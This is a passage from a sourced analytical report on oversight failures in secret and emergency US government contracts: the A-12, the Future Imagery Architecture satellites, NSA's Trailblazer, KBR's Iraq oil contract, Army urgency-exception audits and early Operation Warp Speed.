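Garrett censured and reassigned two officers and asked a third to retire. Betti resigned after the inspector general faulted him. Abba, however, considers Betti the best acquisition chief of the period and says Beach's team had found his actions appropriate. Christle received a medal. According to congressional investigators cited by IMA, D'Angelo and Hafer, who had been right months earlier, received lower performance ratings.

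Secret aircraft programs could succeed, as the Air Force's F-117 stealth attack aircraft did. It entered service in 1983, five years before the Pentagon admitted that it existed, and was bombing Baghdad ten days after the A-12's cancellation. Lockheed had flown two small demonstrators before building the F-117, whereas the A-12 plan had no prototype stage. The A-12's contractors had little experience with the composite materials it needed and had to learn to use them under a price ceiling and an unusually short schedule.

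### Cancellation and 23 years in court

In December 1990 Cheney told the Navy to show why he should not end the programme. Garrett argued for a bailout at a meeting on 5 January 1991. Cheney asked what it would cost, and nobody could tell him. The contractors estimated development at $5.4bn, and the Navy estimated it at $7.5bn. The independent cost group's main estimate, which included the government's own costs, was $10.6bn, and its other scenarios went as high as $17.4bn. Cheney refused the bailout, and the Navy terminated the contract two days later.

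By then the price ceiling was of little use to either side. The Navy estimated that the contractors would have lost $2.7bn under it, and they had already asked the government in June to pay all costs above it. A price ceiling protects a buyer only up to the loss its supplier can survive, and the Pentagon needed both companies for other weapons.

The Navy had accepted $1.33bn of work, made up of six reviews and their supporting data. It demanded back the other $1.35bn it had paid, then let the companies postpone repayment, partly to avoid endangering other defence programmes. The Pentagon did not give GAO the information it had based that decision on, according to GAO's *A-12 Default Termination Issues* (1991).

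The contractors sued. A supplier that defaults must return payments for work the government never accepted, but if the government cancels for its own convenience, it owes the supplier its costs. The contractors said their default was excusable because the government had not shared knowledge they needed about building stealth aircraft, which it had gained from the F-117 and the B-2 bomber. The government invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court to protect national security, and the courts stopped hearing the contractors' defence. The trial court once awarded the contractors $1.2bn, but it later upheld the default, and an appeals court agreed.

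The government wanted the Supreme Court to enforce the default while using secrecy to block the main defence against it. *High Court Hears Oral Argument in State Secrets Privilege Case* (Donohue, 2011) reports that Justice Elena Kagan summed up this position as heads or tails, the government wins. In May 2011 all nine justices rejected it. Antonin Scalia, writing for the court in *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (2011), reasoned that a court that could not hear the defence could not decide whether the contractors had defaulted. Neither side could collect the money it sought, which was $1.2bn for the contractors and $1.35bn for the government. Fed Circuit Blog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* quotes the court as holding that both sides "must have assumed the risk" that state secrets would prevent a decision.

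The ruling left the money where it was. The contractors had spent $3.88bn and received $2.68bn, according to figures from the opinion quoted by Courthouse News, so they were $1.2bn out of pocket. When secrets make a dispute over performance impossible to try, each side keeps the money it already has, so a supplier that has received large advance payments is in a much better position than one still waiting to be paid.

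The two sides settled in January 2014. The Justice Department announced that each company had agreed to provide about $200m in goods or services. General Dynamics gave a credit on a destroyer. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, supplied three electronic warfare jets and a credit on an existing contract.

### What Congress hears about secret programmes

In December 1987, a month before the Navy signed the A-12 contract, Congress passed a law requiring the Defense Secretary to report to the defence committees every year on special access programmes. Under Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the report had to give a short description of each programme, its main milestones, past spending and estimated total cost. A second annual report had to justify any new programmes.

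The secretary can withhold details from these reports, case by case, if including them would harm national security. The details go only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee and of the two appropriations subcommittees on defence. Such programmes are called "waived". At most 12 people learn the details, and fewer if somebody holds two of the posts. In 1944 the War Department briefed seven members of Congress on the atomic bomb.

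Congress tightened the law in November 1990, the month of the Beach report. Since October 1991 the Pentagon has had to notify the committees and wait 30 days before starting a special access programme. The notice rule would not have helped with the A-12, because Congress already knew about the programme and had funded it. The forecast given to its members was wrong, and an annual report based on Elberfeld's figures would have repeated the error.

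The requirement for both annual reports ended on 31 December 2021 under an earlier law that cut back reports to Congress, according to a note printed with section 119. The section still contains the 30-day notice and the waiver rule. The defence act for fiscal 2022 also bars the Defense Secretary from cutting off the committees' existing access to classified programmes, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*. Members can therefore still ask questions if they know what to ask.

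After the A-12, the Pentagon's audit agency promised closer checks on payments, and Abba credits the affair with years of better cost control on large contracts. Problems with secret contracts were harder to fix. GAO had called for independent oversight of special access contracts in 1986, after finding lapses in the tracking of classified documents under one of them. The DoD Inspector General (2017) was still recommending that the audit agency choose managers to receive special access clearance so that they could plan the audits.

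## Two secret intelligence programmes: Future Imagery Architecture and Trailblazer

The A-12 overran even though its contractors had to report their costs every month. Around the end of the 1990s, two American intelligence agencies began classified programmes that, like the A-12, depended on contractors making a major technical advance. The National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates the country's spy satellites, hired Boeing to build a new generation of them under Future Imagery Architecture. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, started Trailblazer, a system for picking out the important messages from the enormous volume it collected. The government cancelled the main part of the satellite programme in 2005 and shut Trailblazer down in 2006.

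The contracts for both programmes are still secret. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists' interviews with officials, who often spoke anonymously, and from one mostly redacted audit.

### A satellite contract with a spending cap

The imaging satellites of the 1990s cost about $1bn each and were the size of a bus. In 1996 a government commission recommended a larger fleet of smaller, cheaper satellites, which could pass over each target more often. The fullest account of what followed is *In Death of Spy Satellite Program, Lofty Plans and Unrealistic Bids* (Taubman, 2007), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 30 people in government and industry.

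Congress thought the satellite office spent too freely, so it capped the programme at $5bn for the first five years and $1bn in any one year. The office also lost the reserve fund it had used to absorb overruns. Dennis Fitzgerald, later its deputy director, said he knew of no programme between 1961 and 1995 that the office had delivered on cost or on schedule. Early in 1997 the office's own acquisition board questioned whether the new satellites were feasible at the price. The office invited bids anyway and made price half of each bidder's score, although price had rarely counted for more than a quarter before.

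Lockheed Martin had built the country's imaging satellites for four decades. Boeing had never built one, so it hired former CIA satellite engineers, including Ed Nowinski, who ran the project, and Robert Kohler. Kohler says he took the cost of a comparable earlier system, adjusted it for inflation and warned Boeing that its bid was about $4bn too low. Nowinski says the team prepared the bid meticulously but concedes that it left little or no margin.

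Fitzgerald thought newcomers had an advantage in such contests because the incumbent knows what the job involves and bids realistically, while the challenger, "out of ignorance or guile", offers something more imaginative with almost nothing to support it. By his count, 16 of the 18 government space programmes reopened to bidding between 1977 and 2002 went to a new contractor. Some of those challengers were presumably better, so the count doesn't show that they fooled the government each time.

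Boeing won the contract for both the optical and radar satellites on 3 September 1999. In *NRO Announces FIA Contract Winner* (1999), the National Reconnaissance Office promised "more capable but less costly" satellites and said the contract's cost was classified. Keith Hall, the director who made the decision, told Taubman he had no real choice. His evaluators had calculated that only Boeing's bid would stay under the cap, and they also thought its design was more innovative. Hall considered the plan moderately risky but workable.

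Some ordinary checks still operated at this stage, in secret. Lockheed Martin protested, which froze the project for several months, and then withdrew. Officials said it did so after the satellite office gave it a small share of the work, so the protest helped Lockheed Martin more than the government. Within a few months, two government cost-estimating groups, one at the Pentagon and one serving the intelligence agencies, calculated that Boeing's plan would exceed the cap. Hall said it was too late by then to reopen the bidding, and the government kept the contract.

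### Boeing supervises itself

In the 1990s the government was handing control of large military projects to their contractors, on the theory that companies would manage engineering and costs better than officials. Boeing was therefore responsible for monitoring its own work. Meanwhile, the satellite office had lost many experienced staff to budget cuts, and Taubman found that it could no longer make sound engineering judgements of its own. Other space programmes had the same trouble. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, a study from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, blames cuts in expert civil servants for the government's weakness in assessing space proposals, and puts cost growth on major projects at 50% to 100%.

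The optical satellite suffered most. Older satellites took sharp pictures partly because they were heavy enough to stay still. Boeing's lighter one had to correct for its own vibration and take both wide views and close-ups. After the award, optical engineers working on the project concluded that nobody could build the design. Suppliers delivered faulty gyroscopes and cables, and some used tin, which spacecraft builders avoid because it deforms in space and can short-circuit electronics. Boeing kept sending reassuring reports. Nowinski says the company did report problems, but adds that "it was certainly in my best interests to be very optimistic".

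In 2002 Peter Teets, the satellite office's new director, appointed a panel of experts to investigate the programme. The panel expected an overrun of $2bn to $3bn but advised him to continue and ask for another $700m, because the country had just suffered the September 11 attacks and wanted better pictures of terrorist camps and weapons plants. Several more panels followed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon May Slash Boeing Contract* reported in September 2005 that Donald Rumsfeld, the Defense Secretary, and John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, were discussing whether to take the optical satellite away from Boeing. Negroponte did so, and Lockheed Martin got the work. Boeing said that it understood the problems and had "taken aggressive action to address them", according to the Associated Press (2005). Boeing kept the work on the radar satellites, four of which were in orbit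 by February 2016.

The reported costs differ widely. Taubman puts the loss at $4bn or more and says Boeing received a $430m cancellation payment. Taubman also reports that estimates for the whole project had reached $18bn by the end. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reports that nearly $10bn was spent on a project planned to cost $5bn to $7bn. *Future Imagery Architecture*, a page on the defence website GlobalSecurity, puts spending from 1999 to 2005 at more than $10bn, including $4bn to $5bn in overruns. The larger totals probably include the radar satellite, which the government kept.

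Closer supervision might not have saved the programme. A. Thomas Young, who led one of the review panels, said the failure was "predetermined on Day 1" because the budget was so small. Young had been an executive at Martin Marietta, which had since become part of the losing bidder, but Kohler, who had worked on Boeing's side, had reached a similar view before the award. Kohler calculated that the government was trying to buy a $9bn system for $5bn, and no inspector could have closed that gap. But better government engineers could have told Hall early on that the optical design would not work, and the government might then have stopped the programme years sooner.

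### Trailblazer and ThinThread

The NSA struggled with the volume of data it was collecting. The Baltimore Sun's *Report criticizes project's oversight*, a January 2006 article for which reporters interviewed 25 intelligence professionals, put it at about two million pieces an hour. A congressional inquiry found that in the three years before September 11 the agency collected more than 30 hints of the attacks without anyone noting them.

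Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, signed the charter for Trailblazer in March 2000. The agency planned to build one integrated system in stages, largely from commercial technology, and to begin initial operation in fiscal 2009. In 2002 it awarded $280m for a demonstration version to a group of companies led by Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). William Black, the NSA deputy director who oversaw the project, had worked at SAIC before Hayden rehired him in 2000, though this alone is not evidence that the award was improper.

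In the 1990s an NSA group that included the mathematician William Binney had developed a prototype called ThinThread, a cheaper system for sifting intercepted communications, with built-in privacy protections for Americans. Hayden chose Trailblazer instead. NSA testers were still evaluating ThinThread for wider use in March 2002, although the agency is usually said to have dropped it three weeks before September 11.

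Auditors later reprinted the testers' results in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). The testers thought the developers' procedures were effective and reported no technical issue that would prevent something (a redaction hides what). But they found no user manual, programme plan or formal way to report a fault. Nobody had written down what the system was supposed to achieve, so nobody could establish whether it had succeeded. The testers considered the thin documentation and staffing serious risks to deploying it.

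ThinThread worked as a prototype, but the tests did not show that it was ready for the whole agency. Most of the testers' complaints, though, were about problems that more people and a modest budget could fix, and Trailblazer had far more of both.

The Baltimore Sun reported that by early 2006 Trailblazer had cost an estimated $1.2bn and had produced a few isolated tools, and schematic drawings that covered most of a wall. The initial plan had more than 1,000 priority items, and three NSA divisions ran the project in turn, each with its own aims. People familiar with the work said SAIC supplied too few staff with the necessary skills and did not refuse unrealistic demands. SAIC referred questions to the NSA, which did not comment. In a 2003 report obtained by the newspaper, the NSA's inspector general found "inadequate management and oversight" of the contractors and overpayment for their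 work.

### The complaint and the audit

In September 2002 Binney and two other former NSA employees, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis, complained to the Defense Department inspector general, who has jurisdiction over the NSA. Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee and retired that year, joined them. They accused the agency of wasting money on Trailblazer, disregarding solutions to urgent national security needs, and altering or suppressing studies. An outsider needed to test the complaint because Binney had helped to create the losing system and was not neutral.

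The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004. They read documents and interviewed NSA and contractor staff, and technical specialists from elsewhere helped with the analysis. They examined only the complaint, not the agency's management controls in general. Their report of December 2004 was top secret. A redacted version came out in June 2011 after freedom-of-information requests by the Project on Government Oversight and others. Most of its pages are partly or wholly blank, and in 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General was still withholding the redacted parts.

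The best-known conclusion is that the NSA might be developing a "less capable" long-term system that would take longer and cost significantly more. Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer for one of the auditors' main witnesses, quoted it in 2011 on the political site Daily Kos and called the audit a complete vindication. She overstated it by presenting some of the complaint's allegations as findings. The auditors themselves were more careful:

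- On waste, they told the NSA that their summary only described the allegation and did not claim that Trailblazer had wasted the money.
- On suppressed studies, they replied that they had documents to support the statement but had promised anonymity to sources who feared reprisal.
- On disregarded solutions, they called the NSA's denial inaccurate, and redactions hide most of their reasons.

In July 2001, consultants to the House Intelligence Committee judged Trailblazer poorly executed and too expensive.

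The NSA disputed much of this. Its managers said the draft left out significant information and included misleading statements. The director replied that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach. The NSA also argued that Trailblazer was meant to change the agency's culture and working methods as well as its tools, that it had already delivered significant capabilities, and that the agency valued ThinThread. Part of this defence is reasonable, since one prototype could not have modernised a whole agency. The claim that Trailblazer delivered significant capabilities is harder to believe, because the NSA has not said publicly what they were.

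The auditors recommended an independent assessment of Trailblazer before the NSA approved its next stage. The agency agreed to set up a review team. The approval date slipped from December 2004 to late in fiscal 2005. In 2005 Hayden told a Senate hearing that the project was several hundred million dollars over budget and years late.

### What happened to the people who complained

Someone who works on a secret programme cannot lawfully take a complaint to a newspaper if the details are classified. They can mainly turn to a supervisor, an inspector general or a cleared member of Congress, and staff tried all three over Trailblazer. When some of them raised their doubts with Roark, Hayden warned the workforce in a memorandum that such actions would "have a serious adverse effect on our efforts to transform N.S.A." Roark took the problems to her chairman, Porter Goss, who rebuffed her.

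The complaint to the inspector general's hotline got further, though the report took 27 months. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, did not sign the complaint but became one of the auditors' most important witnesses. In November 2005 he contacted a reporter at the Baltimore Sun, so he may be among the anonymous sources for its account of Trailblazer.

A month later the New York Times revealed that the NSA was eavesdropping without warrants, and President George W. Bush ordered the FBI to find the source. The investigation led agents to the people behind the 2002 complaint, who had nothing to do with the leak. In 2007 armed agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe and Roark, and later Drake's. The audit's opening pages advertise the hotline and include the statement that "the identity of each writer and caller is fully protected".

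Prosecutors charged none of the complainants, but in 2010 they indicted Drake on ten felony counts, some under the Espionage Act, for allegedly mishandling classified documents, obstructing justice and lying to investigators. In June 2011, days before trial, the government dropped all ten counts, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under a computer-misuse law and received a year's probation. Radack attributes the collapse of the case to unfavourable court rulings and hostile press coverage.

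Drake's supporters regard the prosecution as revenge for his criticism of Trailblazer, while the government maintained that it concerned classified papers. Either way, other employees could see that armed agents had come to the homes of the people who had used the official channel.

### What Congress's intelligence committees knew

Congressional committees knew about many of the problems in both programmes. The House Intelligence Committee had ordered the 2001 study that called Trailblazer poorly executed, and the same consultants reviewed the programme again that December. According to the auditors, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2002 found that the NSA had made "only modest progress" in the area most important to its future. Copies of the 2004 audit went to the leaders of both intelligence committees and of the armed services and defence appropriations panels. By the end of 2004,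 the House committee was also worried that technical and funding problems with the satellites would force bad trade-offs between new systems and old ones.

Members of Congress had therefore heard far more bad news than Cheney gave them about the A-12, but they kept funding the programme. One reason may be that they could not debate it in public. In late 2004 Senators John D. Rockefeller IV and Ron Wyden criticised a different secret programme, a stealth satellite, on the Senate floor without naming it. Starks (2007) reported in *Fight Over Secret Satellite Program Is Revived* that Republican leaders still considered disciplining them. The director of national intelligence cancelled the satellite in 2007.

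### Judging software

Auditors can establish from timesheets and invoices that a contractor charged too much for labour, as the NSA's inspector general did on Trailblazer, but they cannot tell from those records whether the software can find the right message among millions. General Groves could weigh the uranium his plants produced, but an unfinished data system has no comparable measure, and a contractor can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on plans that look like progress. To learn whether the software works, an agency has to run it on real data and have people who understand the task examine the results. NSA testers spent less than three weeks on their formal evaluation of ThinThread. The agency has not released results from any test of ThinThread and Trailblazer on the same data.

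The satellite office lacked engineers who could challenge Boeing's design. The NSA had such people, but those who objected had no say over the contract, and decision-makers heard their expertise mainly as complaints. Technical staff can also favour systems they have built, as Binney may have done, so an agency also needs some evaluators with no system of their own to defend. Both kinds of staff cost very little compared with a $1.2bn programme.

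Former insiders have made a similar case for satellites. In 2006 Nowinski, whom Boeing had by then dismissed, and Kohler published *The Lost Art of Program Management in the Intelligence Community* in the CIA's journal (Nowinski and Kohler, 2006). In a 2025 *Letter to the Editors*, Kohler recalled that the CIA engineering office he once directed was known for delivering programmes on time and within budget (Kohler, 2025). He was praising his own office, and Fitzgerald remembered the satellite programmes of that era very differently.

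The agencies' own remedies changed who approved programmes and how they were built. By 2008 senior officials had taken away the satellite office's power to approve the stages of two later programmes, according to *NRO Loses Decision Powers on Hush Hush Program* (2008). This moved the decisions to more senior officials but did not by itself add engineers. The NSA replaced Trailblazer with Turbulence, which it built in small, inexpensive pieces so that a failure would cost less. By 2007 members of Congress were complaining that Turbulence, too, was over budget and badly led.

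## The secret contract to repair Iraq's oil fields, and the urgency exception today

In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, the Army Corps of Engineers hired Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), a subsidiary of the oil services company Halliburton, to repair Iraq's oil fields and keep them running. The contract, called Restore Iraqi Oil, was urgent and secret. The Corps invited no other bids and agreed to reimburse whatever the work reasonably cost, and KBR eventually billed nearly $2.5bn. Unlike the contracts for the spy satellites and Trailblazer, this one soon became public, so the record of the auditors' objections and the Army's response is fairly complete.

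### Why KBR was the only candidate

The Pentagon feared that Iraqi forces would burn the country's oil fields, as they had burned Kuwait's in 1991. In November 2002 the Army paid KBR $1.9m to plan the repairs, under an existing logistics contract. According to GAO's *Rebuilding Iraq* (2004), a review of 25 early reconstruction awards, officials thought no other company was as well placed to write the plan, because KBR already knew about the military's plans for the war. They also recognised that month that the company that wrote the plan would be best placed to carry it out.

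By March the Corps had justified skipping competition under the exception for work that only one responsible source can do, rather than the urgency exception. It gave three reasons: the planning was classified, KBR had taken part in it, and the war was about to start. The Army's senior procurement executive approved the written justification. GAO found it lawful, though it noted that the Army had cited the wrong exception. Because the Army had kept the requirement unpublished on security grounds, its own rules required it to cite national security and to seek offers from as many companies as practicable. GAO thought the error made no practical difference, since the Army had reasonably concluded that there was only one candidate.

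GAO was harsher about the $1.9m planning order. Planning oil repairs fell outside the logistics contract, so the Army should have justified in writing why it was giving KBR the work without competition, but it did not. The Army had in effect chosen its supplier four months before the main contract, through an order worth less than a thousandth of the final bill.

Officials said there was no time for the usual 45 days of bidding, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US to solicit competitive bids for Iraq oil field upgrades*. That is hard to accept, because planning had begun in November and the Corps itself ran a limited competition in March 2003 for construction work in the same region, signing up three firms. Secrecy is a better defence, because bidders would have had to learn about a war plan while diplomats were still negotiating with Iraq, and each extra company would have raised the risk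 of a leak. But the Corps could have asked two or three firms with security clearance to bid, and GAO's account does not suggest that it tried.

The choice of KBR also looked bad because Vice-President Dick Cheney had run Halliburton until 2000. Two Democratic congressmen, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, asked GAO to find out whether the Pentagon had favoured the company. The documented reason for the award was KBR's head start, which would have led to the same choice without any favouritism.

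### Starting work before agreeing the price

The contract's ceiling was $7bn, which the Pentagon had at one point thought was the most damage Iraq might do to its oil fields. Retreating troops set fire to only a handful of wells, but Iraq ran short of fuel, and the Corps used the contract to import it. The Corps issued ten task orders, split between fuel and repairs.

Government Executive's *Report says Defense weighed audit findings on questioned payments* (2007) explains that KBR's profit consisted of a fixed fee of 2% of the negotiated estimated cost, plus an award fee of up to 5% that depended on how well the government thought it had performed. On an estimate of $2.4bn, the fixed fee would be $48m and the award fee up to $120m. According to an article by CorpWatch, which investigates companies, the bonuses more than doubled the guaranteed profit, and KBR earned them largely by being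 on time.

The fixed fee was supposed to depend on an estimate agreed by both sides. To save time, the Corps let KBR start before agreeing on an estimate, which the rules permit if the parties settle the terms within about 180 days. They missed that deadline on orders placed in March and May 2003, and the terms were still open in March 2004. Terms were also overdue on five other Iraq orders, including two for jobs that had been finished for more than a year. Together the six came to nearly $1.8bn.

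A late agreement weakens the contract's incentives. GAO pointed out that an award fee for controlling costs achieves little when most of the money has already been spent. The fixed fee, set at 2% of the estimated cost, has a similar problem. If the two sides negotiate the estimate after the contractor has spent the money, it will be close to the actual cost, and the fee will be close to 2% of whatever the contractor spent. A slow negotiation can thus produce nearly the same result as a percentage fee without breaking the federal ban on such fees.

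### Fuel from Kuwait

In December 2003 the Defense Contract Audit Agency challenged KBR's bills for trucking petrol into Iraq from Kuwait. KBR was charging about $2.27 a gallon, compared with $1.18 for petrol from Turkey, and the auditors thought the government might have overpaid by up to $61m by the end of September. KBR said its prices were fair. Its Kuwaiti subcontractor refused to hand over its cost data, and within days of the challenge the Corps excused KBR from providing it. The auditors therefore lost the usual way to check a price set without competition.

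The disputed sum grew as the auditors worked through the ten task orders. The Los Angeles Times (2005) put it at at least $108m in April 2005. GAO's later review put the total at $221m, nearly all of it for fuel, while KBR reported $275m to investors. The figures probably differ because the auditors dropped or revised some of their objections.

In February 2006 the Army agreed to pay almost all of KBR's disputed costs. It withheld about $9m of $221.9m, and only $3.81m of the $208m that concerned fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *KBR to Get Back Most of Disputed Iraq Costs*. *Army to Pay Halliburton Unit* (Glanz, 2006) reported the Army's explanation that KBR's questionable business practices had sometimes raised its costs, but that the company had mostly done as well as could be expected in the haste and danger of war. The Army believed it had to reimburse everything except a few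 penalties. Halliburton's spokeswoman said the decision showed that talk of "overcharges" was uninformed.

She had a point about the word, since auditors "question" a cost when they think it is not an acceptable basis for a reasonable price, which is far from proof that anyone cheated. Still, the Army normally withheld more than half of what its auditors recommended in those years, and here it withheld about 4%. In July 2007 GAO attributed the difference largely to the late negotiations. KBR had already spent nearly all the money before the two sides agreed what the work should cost, so the Army had to decide whether to leave KBR with a loss on fuel that Iraqis had already used.

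Most of the money for the contract was Iraqi. About $1.5bn came from Iraqi oil revenue and assets seized from Saddam Hussein's government, and $900m from American taxpayers, according to Glanz. An auditing board sponsored by the United Nations recommended in November 2005 that the United States repay some or all of the $208m. Iraqis had no part in choosing KBR or settling its bills, and GAO's 2004 review left out contracts paid for entirely with Iraqi funds.

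### The official who objected

Bunnatine Greenhouse was the Corps's most senior contracting official, and the award needed her signature. She objected to the contract's length, which was two years with options for three more. She argued that if the emergency justified skipping competition, one year was long enough to arrange a proper competition. She signed, but wrote her reservation by hand beside her signature. She also objected to KBR's representatives attending a meeting where officials were discussing the contract's terms.

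In October 2004 her lawyers asked the Army for an independent investigation. The following June she told a panel of Democratic members of Congress that the contract was the worst abuse she had seen in her career. The Corps demoted her that August, citing poor performance reviews, and her lawyers called it retaliation. The government settled her case in 2011 for $970,000, including legal fees.

Unlike the NSA employees who complained about Trailblazer, Greenhouse had a formal role in approving the contract. Her objection therefore went on the permanent record, but it did not stop the award. Later events supported her objection to the contract's length. In January 2004, ten months after the award, the Corps replaced Restore Iraqi Oil with two competitively bid contracts, one for the north of the country and one for the south. Companies from any country could bid, although the Pentagon had limited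 some other reconstruction contracts to firms from its allies. KBR won the southern contract and Parsons won the northern one.

### Losses across two wars

The oil contract was one of many awarded without full and open competition. Agencies awarded all 14 of the new contracts that GAO reviewed in 2004 this way. GAO found legal grounds for doing so in every case, though the State Department had cited a doubtful legal ground. GAO found more problems with the 11 task orders that agencies placed under existing contracts. Seven were wholly or partly outside the scope of the underlying contract, and GAO had doubts about two more.

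Two of the seven went to SAIC, the company that led the Trailblazer demonstration. The Pentagon hired it, under a contract meant for management advice to federal agencies, to set up Iraqi television, radio and newspapers and to recruit experts for reconstruction. On the media order, SAIC bought about $7m of equipment and services that the Pentagon had not authorised, including a Hummer and a pickup truck, and chartered a flight to deliver them. Officials then added the purchases to the approved list. The government had hardly any contracting staff in Iraq at the time to notice the purchases.

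Speed did not always rule out competition. On 31 May 2003 the occupation authority asked for a company to train the new Iraqi army. The Army used the urgency exception, received five proposals and signed a contract on 25 June. The process took 25 days, less than the 45 that the Corps had considered too long for the oil work.

Nobody has a precise total for what was lost. GAO's *Iraq Contract Costs* (2006) reports that in the three years to February 2006 the Pentagon's auditors questioned $2.1bn of costs on Iraq contracts and found another $1.4bn without enough paperwork. Those sums overstate the loss on the contracts examined, because the government later accepted some of the costs, but they leave out contracts that the auditors never reached. The Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress created to study both Iraq and Afghanistan, estimated in 2011 that the United States had lost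 between $31bn and $60bn to waste and fraud, out of about $206bn spent on contracts and grants. It assumed that waste took 10% to 20% of the money and fraud another 5% to 9%. Those percentages were informed judgements, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

In September 2006 GAO told Congress that the United States had generally missed its goals for Iraqi oil, electricity and water. The war and the looting would have made those goals hard to reach under any contract.

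### How the urgency exception works

An agency that uses the urgency exception must justify it in writing, though it may do so after the award. The contract is normally limited to a year unless a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances apply. *Unusual and compelling urgency* (2025), part of the Army's supplement to the federal rules, assigns that finding to the assistant secretary in charge of acquisition, who may delegate it.

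Congress added the one-year limit in 2008, after the Iraq contracts. It would have addressed Greenhouse's complaint, because under it agencies must begin planning a competition almost at once. An exception for a single responsible source, like the one the Corps cited for KBR, has no such limit.

Agencies can easily abuse the permission to justify an award after making it. In 2003 the Corps gave three firms contracts worth up to $100m each, then ordered more electrical work in Iraq than those maximums allowed. It wrote its justification for the original contracts in August, five months after signing them, and a second one in September to raise each maximum to $500m. By the end of March 2004 the Army had approved neither. By the time officials review such a justification, the work is under way and refusing approval would achieve little.

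Urgent contracts can also grow beyond their written justifications. GAO reviewed such contracts at the Department of Homeland Security, and Homeland Security Today describes two of its examples. An order for tents to shelter migrants at the southern border grew by almost $20m before officials wrote a new justification. Extending a training contract raised its cost from about $677,000 to $4.4m, and officials could find no written approval. GAO also found that the Corps, repeating its earlier practices, awarded $4.3bn of border wall contracts without competition and started some of them before settling the specifications or the cost.

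In 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General examined 13 noncompetitive Army contracts for Ukraine, worth $1.3bn, and concluded that the Army had justified skipping competition. Its follow-up, *Audit of the Army's Administration of Noncompetitive Contracts in Support of Ukraine* (2026), found problems with how the Army managed such contracts after signing them. Too few staff were overseeing $4.5bn of service contracts, and the Army did not make sure that suppliers met all the requirements, according to Briseño (2026), in *DOD Watchdog Finds Army's Ukraine Contracts Oversight Lax*.

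The findings of another DoD Office of Inspector General audit closely resemble what happened with the oil contract. The audit covered 24 Army contracts on which work began before the parties had agreed the terms. The Army mismanaged 18 of them, worth $6.2bn, by missing deadlines for proposals and final terms or by failing to adjust the supplier's profit as the rules require. Contracting officers could have withheld payments or imposed terms themselves, but did neither.

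### The 2026 audit of Army contracts

In November 2026 the inspector general published the broadest recent audit of the urgency exception. Between July 2023 and July 2025 the Pentagon spent $17.9bn under the exception, of which the Army spent $16.1bn, or about 90%. Auditors examined 46 of the Army's contracts and found that 35 had broken at least one requirement, according to UA.News' *Audit found problems in 35 of 46 urgent U.S. Army contracts*, which summarises a Defense News report. They thought the Army might have improperly limited competition on contracts worth $142.3m and overpaid as a result.

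In one case, an official used the urgency exception for an $11m contract to continue essential training, because the old contract was about to expire and nobody had finished arranging a new one. Poor planning does not qualify as urgency under the rules. The Army also used the exception to spend $93,800 on two horses for ceremonial funerals. A purchase that small should have gone through the government's simplified procedure, which is quick and would have encouraged suppliers to compete.

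The Defense News headline of Seck (2026), *Army misused emergency contracts for billions in purchases, IG finds*, is stronger than these figures support. The $16.1bn is everything the Army bought under the exception, and the auditors did not examine most of it. Breaking "at least one requirement" can also mean anything from an unjustified award to a paperwork mistake. The inspector general asked the Army to check the accuracy of its contract reports, which suggests that some of the problems were clerical. If officials often record the wrong legal authority, the $16.1bn total may be unreliable.

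The Army's acquisition office objected that 46 contracts were too few to support the findings. That objection is weak on its own. If the auditors had picked the 46 at random, the true share of contracts with a problem would very likely lie between about 62% and 86%, and even 62% would be bad. How they picked the contracts matters more. The auditors planned to work at "select Army contracting centers", according to the notice that opened the audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army’s Use of Unusual and Compelling Urgency Authority* (2025), and a sample from a few offices may not represent the whole Army. Nobody can scale up the $142.3m, either, without knowing how large the sampled contracts were.

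The Army is carrying out the inspector general's recommendations, which include clearer guidance on when officials may limit competition. It also plans its own review, due by 1 March 2027, of whether the problems are widespread. Any changes to training or policy would follow by 1 May.

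## Operation Warp Speed, 2020–2021

On 15 May 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Pentagon announced Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop, manufacture and buy Covid-19 vaccines. Its goal, according to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, was to deliver 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021. Americans received the first injections on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus and faster than for any earlier vaccine. Supply was slow at first, with 63.7 million doses released by the end of January 2021, but by 27 March the government had distributed about 180 million.

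The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services had committed at least $20bn by then. They used many of the exemptions that had caused problems elsewhere, including one that let work begin before the terms were settled.

### Six vaccines, three technologies

The programme backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Moderna, and Pfizer with the German company BioNTech, used messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry similar instructions. Novavax and Sanofi used the viral protein itself. Only the protein method had produced a licensed vaccine before, but officials thought the other two could be faster, and they wanted alternatives in case one technology failed. General Groves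 had also pursued several routes to the atomic bomb in case one failed.

Drug companies normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, partly because later stages are so expensive. Under Warp Speed they combined or overlapped trials and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. By January 2021 five of the six companies had begun commercial-scale production, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised only two vaccines. The government had agreed to bear much of the loss if a trial failed and the finished doses became worthless.

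Each company still tested its vaccine for safety in a small group before starting a large trial. The FDA authorised the first two vaccines on evidence that they were about 95% effective, after the companies had monitored volunteers for about two months.

### Who carried the risk

GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) compares the terms of the first production awards, each for 100 million vaccine doses. Pfizer agreed to be paid only after it delivered authorised doses. The other five companies received payments for reaching milestones, whether or not the FDA authorised their vaccines.

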